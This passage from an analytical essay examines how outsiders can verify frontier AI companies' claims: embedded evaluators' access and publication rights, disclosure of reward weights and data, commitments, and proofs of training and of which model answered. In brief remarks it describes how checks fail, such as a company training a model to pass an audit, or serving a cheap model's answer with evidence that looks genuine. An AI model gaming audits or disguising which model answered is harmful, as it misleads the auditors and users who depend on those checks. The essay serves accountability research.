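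Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. They will give their complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can question OpenAI's executives about anything alarming. But the members also help oversee the company, so their silence would be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

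Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a finding would help someone attack the system. It is harder to justify for a fact about a finished training run, such as the weight OpenAI gave to user ratings, because there is nothing left to fix.

Critics think the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage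 someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before it fired him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak may have reasons to resent the company, but Transluce's description of its access supports his criticism.

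### The dispute over publication

Companies and evaluators argued over these terms before announcing them. Reuters, citing two people who knew about the talks, reported on October 13 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two companies at once.

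According to the two sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, although Anthropic's chief executive had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8, a week before it announced METR's access.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could tell readers about large cuts. Readers need to know which of Anthropic's two policies applied to a particular report, because a newer evaluator may not have the same freedom to publish as METR.

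Paying evaluators raises a separate problem. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A headline in The Next Web says that Anthropic is paying the firm and has acknowledged that evaluation should not work this way. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for stricter terms: full editorial control for evaluators, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings.

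Transluce clearly meets the last condition because it refused payment. It is less clear that Goodfire does. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Its research may still be excellent, but readers should probably treat it as help with OpenAI's training rather than as an independent check.

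### What a confidential inspection can prove

Confidential inspection is the most realistic way to check reward weights at a frontier company. It avoids most of the competitive harm of publication, and an inspector can use records that no public test could reconstruct. Suppose a training log lists each answer's scores and total reward. An inspector could then calculate the weights from two entries, even though they could not be determined from the model's behaviour alone. In the earlier example, answer A scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for preference, for a total of 1.2, while B scores 0 and 0.9, for a total of 0.9. B's total implies a preference weight of 1, and A's total then implies that the correctness weight is also 1.

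An inspector could then state publicly that the company's description of its rewards matched the log, without publishing the numbers. But readers would have to trust that the log was genuine and complete, that the inspector understood it, and that the company hadn't steered the inspector away from other runs. On the scale of evidence used earlier, this would be a level 3 claim, which only another outsider with the same access could refute.

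Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main difficulty in its title. Having access doesn't show that an evaluator examined the right records or would have recognised a fault. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's access to Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

A rough calculation shows how much the details of an inspection matter. Suppose a reader thinks a company's claim about its rewards is 50% likely to be true. Suppose also that an inspector who examines the relevant records would expose a false claim 80% of the time and never reject a true one.

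| Inspection | Chance of a clean result if the claim is false | Reader's confidence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the relevant records and can publish freely | 20% | 83% |
| Same, but the company suppresses half of the unfavourable findings | 60% | about 63% |
| Has only a 30% chance of examining the relevant records | 76% | 57% |

In this example, a narrow scope weakens a clean result more than a company's power to suppress findings does, though other numbers could reverse the order. A reader who doesn't know what the inspector examined should therefore conclude very little from a clean result. Transluce's promise to list the requests that OpenAI declined and METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss are valuable for this reason.

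Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. This would help readers because a report on a specific claim has a clear scope, unlike a general statement that evaluators found nothing alarming.

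GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Frequent reports would suit routing especially well, since Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in its first two months. But customers' requests are not among the three areas GovAI wants companies to cover first: monitoring AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, and model alignment.

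Competence is harder for the public to judge than scope. Few people outside the frontier companies have run reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-6, and many who have used to work for one of them. A former employee may know which log to ask for but still have friends at the company or shares in it. An evaluator without such ties might miss a fault that would never appear in a list of rewards, like the interrupted answers that DeepSeek had to guard against.

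A second inspector would help with both problems. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the companies' employees. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to tell whether one company's practices are unusual. A ban on working at two companies at once, which the companies discussed in October, would reduce the risk of leaks but make it much harder to compare companies.

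## What a checkable disclosure would contain

A useful way to decide what a company should disclose is to start with a claim and ask what someone would need to know to prove it wrong. Three claims are especially common in model releases.

| Claim | What the company would disclose | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "This reward improved the model" | The reward components, their weights, the normalisation, the schedule, the typical spread within a group, and the result of a run without the reward | Recalculate rewards from the training logs; test both models on new questions |
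| "This data caused the gain" | The share of each kind of data, its measured overlap with the tests, and the result of a run without it | Search the data for test questions; recalculate the score without them |
| "Users get the model we tested" | A version identifier on each response, a dated change log, notice of every fallback, and routing shares by topic | Match identifiers to model files; compare the shares with serving logs |

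### Rewards

One small developer has already disclosed most of what the first row requires. Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues, in *Domyn-Small*, describe a 10-billion-parameter open-weight model from the European company Domyn. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems, the reward was:

reward = 3 × correctness + format − length penalty

The correctness score was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.8 if the checking program failed. Format added at most 1, and the length penalty rose steadily to 0.25 at the limit of 8,192 tokens. The company discloses that it used 55,373 problems, generated eight answers to each, and normalised the total reward within each group. A reader can calculate that the worst correct answer scored 2.75 and the best wrong answer scored 1, so format and brevity could never outweigh correctness.

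Readers can also compare the numbers with one another. The average reward at the end of this stage was 1.55. If nearly all the answers had the right format and the checking program rarely failed, only 18–27% of them were correct. The problems may have been hard, or the program may have failed often. A reader could ask Domyn which explanation is right, but couldn't have raised the question if the company had written only that it rewarded correctness, format and brevity.

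A full disclosure would add how much each score typically varied within a group, since a weight is hard to interpret without that figure, and the results of a run with one component removed. Domyn publishes scores from before and after the whole stage. Accuracy on one set of mathematics questions rose from 68.8% to 81.6%, while a measure of instruction-following fell from 76.5% to 74.3%. To find out whether the length penalty contributed to either change, Domyn would have to repeat the stage without it. That would take as much compute as the original stage, and testing three components separately would take three extra runs. A frontier company could reasonably use a smaller model for these runs if it said so, though the evidence would be weaker.

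### Data

A company has to state the units of its training data figures as well as the percentages. Mathematics made up 14.0% of Domyn's fine-tuning examples but 23.7% of the text the model learned to write, presumably because worked solutions are long. For the last stage of reinforcement learning, Domyn says only that it gave mathematics and instruction-following more weight than they had in the public dataset it started from.

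To measure overlap, the company would search its training data for each test question, explain what it counted as a match, and publish the score with and without the matches. Suppose a test has 200 questions, of which 40 were in the training data, and the model gets 95% of those right and 70% of the others. The overall score is 75%, but 70% is a better estimate of the model's ability, unless the 40 questions were easier than the rest.

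An auditor could check for overlap between test questions and training data without reading the whole dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of access in which someone submits a document and learns only whether it is in the training data. The auditor could submit test questions this way, although a reworded question might not produce a match. It is much harder to confirm that the company has searched all its data, because an auditor doesn't know what to look for in a dataset the company never mentioned.

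### The model that users get

A version identifier is useful only if it changes whenever the model's answers might change. In early 2026, changes to the default effort and system prompt made Claude Code worse, but no one could have learned of them from the name "Claude Opus". The identifier should therefore cover the whole configuration, including the system prompt, effort setting, numerical precision and safety classifiers.

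Anthropic already labels each fallback response with the model that wrote it, but it describes the frequency of fallbacks in words, warning users on its help page to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity. It charges for some blocked requests about biology, distillation and frontier model development because, it says, its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. Anthropic must have measured those rates to compare them, but the page doesn't give them.

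### A specimen

The table below is a disclosure form for an imaginary closed model called Heron 2. An auditor here is an outsider whom the company allows to inspect its records.

| Field | Entry | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | heron-2-2026-11-20, sent with every response | Auditor, by matching it to the model and settings in use |
| Reward components | Correctness (0 or 1), human preference (0 to 1), length penalty (0 to 1) | Auditor, from training logs |
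| Weights | Correctness 1; preference 0.4–0.6; length 0.1–0.3; exact values after one year | Auditor, from training logs |
| Normalisation | Weighted scores added, then normalised within groups of 16 answers | Auditor, from training code |
| Schedule | Preference weight zero for the first 70% of steps | Auditor, from training logs |
| Typical spread within a group | Correctness 0.40; preference 0.08; length 0.10; no spread in correctness in 5% of groups | Auditor, from training logs |
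| Run without the preference reward | New mathematics questions: 71% with it, 72% without; readers preferred the model trained with it in 58% of comparisons | Auditor, by testing both models |
| Post-training mixture, by tokens | Code 40%, mathematics 25%, agent tasks 20%, conversation 15% | Auditor, from the data |
| Overlap with the main science test | 5% of questions; score 78% with them, 77% without | Auditor, by searching the data |
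| Change log | November 20: release. December 4: default effort lowered from high to medium | Users can test for a listed change; an auditor can look for missing ones |
| Fallback notice | Every fallback labelled with the model that answered | Users can see labels; an auditor can look for unlabelled fallbacks |
| Share of requests routed to a smaller model | Coding 5–10%, medicine 20–30%, other topics 10–15% | Auditor, from serving logs |
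| Classifier thresholds | Withheld because they would help attackers | Auditor |
| Commitment | Hash of the exact values, published November 19 | Anyone can confirm the date; an auditor can confirm the contents |

Users can check very little of this themselves. If the company gave no auditor access, most entries would be level 5 claims (bare assertions), though more precise than usual.

The most serious objection to publishing a form like this is that rivals might copy from it. Giving ranges instead of exact weights reduces that risk, and readers can still learn a good deal from them. Multiplying each weight by the spread of its scores shows that correctness contributed about 8 to 12.5 times as much variation to Heron 2's total reward as preference did. In the 5% of groups where all the answers were equally correct, though, differences in reward came entirely from preference and length. A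 rival would learn this too, but would not have the exact weights, the graders or the training problems.

Publishing the exact values a year late would also help, because companies replace their models quickly. A company's best ideas may stay valuable for longer, so it could disclose some fields only to the auditor and tell the public which ones.

The form withholds thresholds because attackers could probe them if they were published, but routing shares would help attackers much less. An attacker can already see from Anthropic's labels whether a particular request caused a fallback, and would learn little more from knowing that 20–30% of medical questions cause one.

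### Commitments made before release

A company can make delayed and auditor-only disclosures more credible by publishing a commitment, which lets it show later that it hasn't rewritten them. The company writes its exact reward weights in a file, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which converts any file into a short code. It publishes the code before release and later gives the file to an auditor, who hashes it again and checks that the codes match.

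A commitment needs two properties, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls hiding and binding. Hiding means that nobody can learn the file's contents from the code. Without the random number, if each of three weights had 100 plausible values, an outsider could hash all one million combinations and see which matched. Binding means that the company can't find a different file with the same code.

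A company can commit to a dataset in a similar way. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each document, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The company can prove that a document belongs to a set of a million by revealing only about 20 other hashes.

Commitments take very little effort, but the committed file may be false from the start. A company could also commit to several files and later reveal whichever suited it best, so it should publish one numbered list of all its commitments. The order of events also matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification procedure in which the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so a dishonest company could train a model specifically to pass the audit.

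### Proving what a model was trained on

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way for a developer to convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model:

1. The developer hashes the dataset and uses the result to set the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one document changes both, so it is hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that leads to the same model.
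2. The developer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to the auditor with the data and code.
3. The auditor measures how well each checkpoint predicts the text it has just been trained on. Models briefly remember recent text better than other text, so a checkpoint that doesn't show this pattern is suspicious.
4. The auditor looks for unusually large jumps between checkpoints and retrains a few sections to see whether the results match.

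The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the auditor samples 1% of the data, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues tried them mainly on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and also on other models with up to 1 billion parameters.

The method can miss a modest amount of extra data added to a few sections of training. If a developer divides training into 100 sections and the auditor retrains five at random, the auditor has a 68% chance of picking at least one altered section when 20 were altered, but only a 5% chance when one was. The method also exposes the developer's confidential data to the auditor. Most importantly for reward claims, Choi and colleagues say the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes and nobody can fix that data in advance.

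*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that requires less trust in the auditor. The system records a compact fingerprint of the parameters at every update and links the records in a signed chain, so altering any record breaks the chain. It also replays randomly chosen updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. A verifier can then ask whether a particular example was in the training data without learning how the developer trained the model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with this method took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory.

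DeepSeek's V4-Pro has about 800 times as many parameters, so the overhead for frontier models is uncertain. The practical version also relies on a small program running on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma have to assume the developer can't forge its behaviour. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could give stronger guarantees. But Liu and Sharma think they are usually too slow, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving how a model was trained as substantially harder than proving that a finished model produced an answer.

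For rewards, committing to the training log may be more practical than proving the whole run. The company would commit to each batch of answers, scores and total rewards as training produced it. Afterwards, the auditor would pick entries at random and rerun the graders on them. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the trainer likewise finishes and posts its commitments before anyone selects what to inspect. If a company had falsified 1% of the entries, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

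This check would catch a false weight or a grader that behaved differently from its description. To establish that the log covered the whole run, or that the run produced the released model, the auditor would also need to examine the company's checkpoints and account for its computing power. A grader that is a model may give slightly different scores the second time, so the auditor would have to allow for some variation.

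### Proving which model answered

Some chips can help prove which model is running, through a method called hardware attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts in a protected part of the chip, the hardware hashes the program and the model files and signs the result with the key. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the model the auditor tested.

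Attestation covers only the machines that provide it. A company could use attested chips for the auditor and other chips for customers, unless every response carried a signature. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer keeping the keys safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested evaluations in the protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small, non-production systems. The paper classifies full hardware attestation as infeasible at present and says it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon.

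Another approach, verifiable inference, has the server attach evidence of its calculations to each answer. The best-documented method is TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As a model generates text, its last layer produces thousands of numbers for each token. Every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest and encodes them in 258 bytes. A verifier with the same model processes the prompt and the finished answer, then checks whether its largest numbers match the server's, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the answer again because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

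Ong and colleagues detected every substitution among the models they tested and every hidden prompt, including a short one telling the model to praise tacos. Creating the evidence took 0.26 milliseconds per token. They put the time for zkLLM, an older method based on zero-knowledge proofs, at 986 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.

Ong and colleagues' method has a serious weakness for checking a commercial service. A company could send the user a cheap model's answer and have the advertised model merely process the finished text, which would produce evidence that looks genuine. Ong and colleagues also had trouble reliably distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit precision, and they expect small prompt changes or slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

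Several 2026 projects have tried to reduce the overhead of such checks or make them more thorough. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports less than 1% overhead for the server on recent open-weight models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tests for substitution and reduced precision on models of up to 70 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) shows that the number of checks needed depends heavily on which calculations the verifier can examine. In a simulation of 8-bit precision on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, faulty blocks accounted for 68% of the computation when the verifier could examine individual matrix multiplications, but only 3% when it could examine only the boundaries between layers. If the verifier chose blocks in proportion to the computation they required, it would need three checks in the first case and about 90 in the second for a 95% chance of finding a fault.

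These methods are easiest to use with open-weight models. TOPLOC, for example, requires the verifier to have the model's parameters, so a ChatGPT user would have to rely on an auditor. *NanoZK* (2026) aims to remove this requirement with a separate zero-knowledge proof for each layer. It also notes that only contracts currently deter companies from substituting models. Even a perfect proof would show only which model answered a request, so to check a routing share, an auditor would need proofs for a representative sample of real requests, sorted by topic.

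### What existing proposals cover

No single proposal covers the whole specimen, but three existing ones together cover much of it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its checklist includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and what result would have disproved the company's conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company shows it to an independent party, whose statement appears in the report. The same arrangement would suit disclosure fields on rewards and routing that only auditors can see.

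Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the checklist with reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and none met the other seven. They also found that one test format hid a difference between two models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct choice per question. When the test's developer later used its recommended format, in which a question can have several correct choices, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

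*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes by which of 17 components a developer publishes under open licences. Class III requires the final parameters and basic documents, Class II adds training and evaluation code, and Class I adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. Classes II and I both require reinforcement learning code, so the framework is the only one of the three proposals that would normally make reward formulas public. But a company that keeps its parameters secret can't qualify for any class.

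Brundage and colleagues propose audits at four levels of assurance. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing a system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they also examine samples of training logs, reproduce some internal tests, and use statistical signatures to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited. The third adds full access to models and training data, and the fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception. Audit conclusions would lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, for example after a major change in routing. Readers could use a version identifier and change log to see when that happened.

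| Field in the specimen | STREAM | Model Openness Framework | Frontier AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Version tested | Parameters released | Match with the deployed model, from level 2 |
| Reward weights | No | Through the code, from Class II | Possible from training logs, from level 2 |
| Run without a reward | No | Outsiders could perform one, at Class I | Not a stated requirement |
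| Data mixture and test overlap | No | Outsiders could measure both, at Class I | Auditors could measure both, at level 3 |
| Change log | No | No | Monitoring for changes, from level 2 |
| Fallbacks and routing | Only safeguards active during tests | No | Yes, as part of the deployed system |

### Empty answers and small developers

Companies might respond to any required form with vague prose. Shen and colleagues describe three ways data disclosure rules fail. The rule may require the wrong facts for its purpose, nobody may check that the facts are true, or the disclosure may not change what anyone does. California's AB 2013, for example, requires a description of the training data, but most such descriptions would be extremely hard for an outsider to verify with only the finished model.

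A disclosure that starts from a claim and a way to check it addresses the first problem. To address the second, each field should require a number with a unit, a range, or the word "withheld" with a reason, and an auditor should check a random sample of fields. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors, like financial auditors, draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

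The third problem is harder to solve. Most chatbot users would gain nothing from learning that the model's preference weight was 0.5. They might benefit indirectly if evaluators used the figure to find a fault, or if business customers refused to buy a model whose routing shares were secret. Neither is certain, so a regulator should probably begin with the fields someone has already asked for, such as change logs and fallback rates.

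Small developers could fill in many of the fields cheaply because the numbers are already in their configuration files. Domyn's report suggests this is realistic. Audits and removal runs cost much more. Brundage and colleagues guess that a first-level audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, and a second-level audit $1 million or more. The first-level audit would add 3–6% to the $10 million that IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost, and a far higher percentage to the cost of a university group's model.

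Under a fair rule, every developer would therefore disclose the numbers it already has, but only the largest companies would have to provide audits and removal runs. California's law on frontier AI already limits its strictest duties to the largest companies. Small developers that publish their data and checkpoints could skip the audit, since outsiders could do much of the checking.
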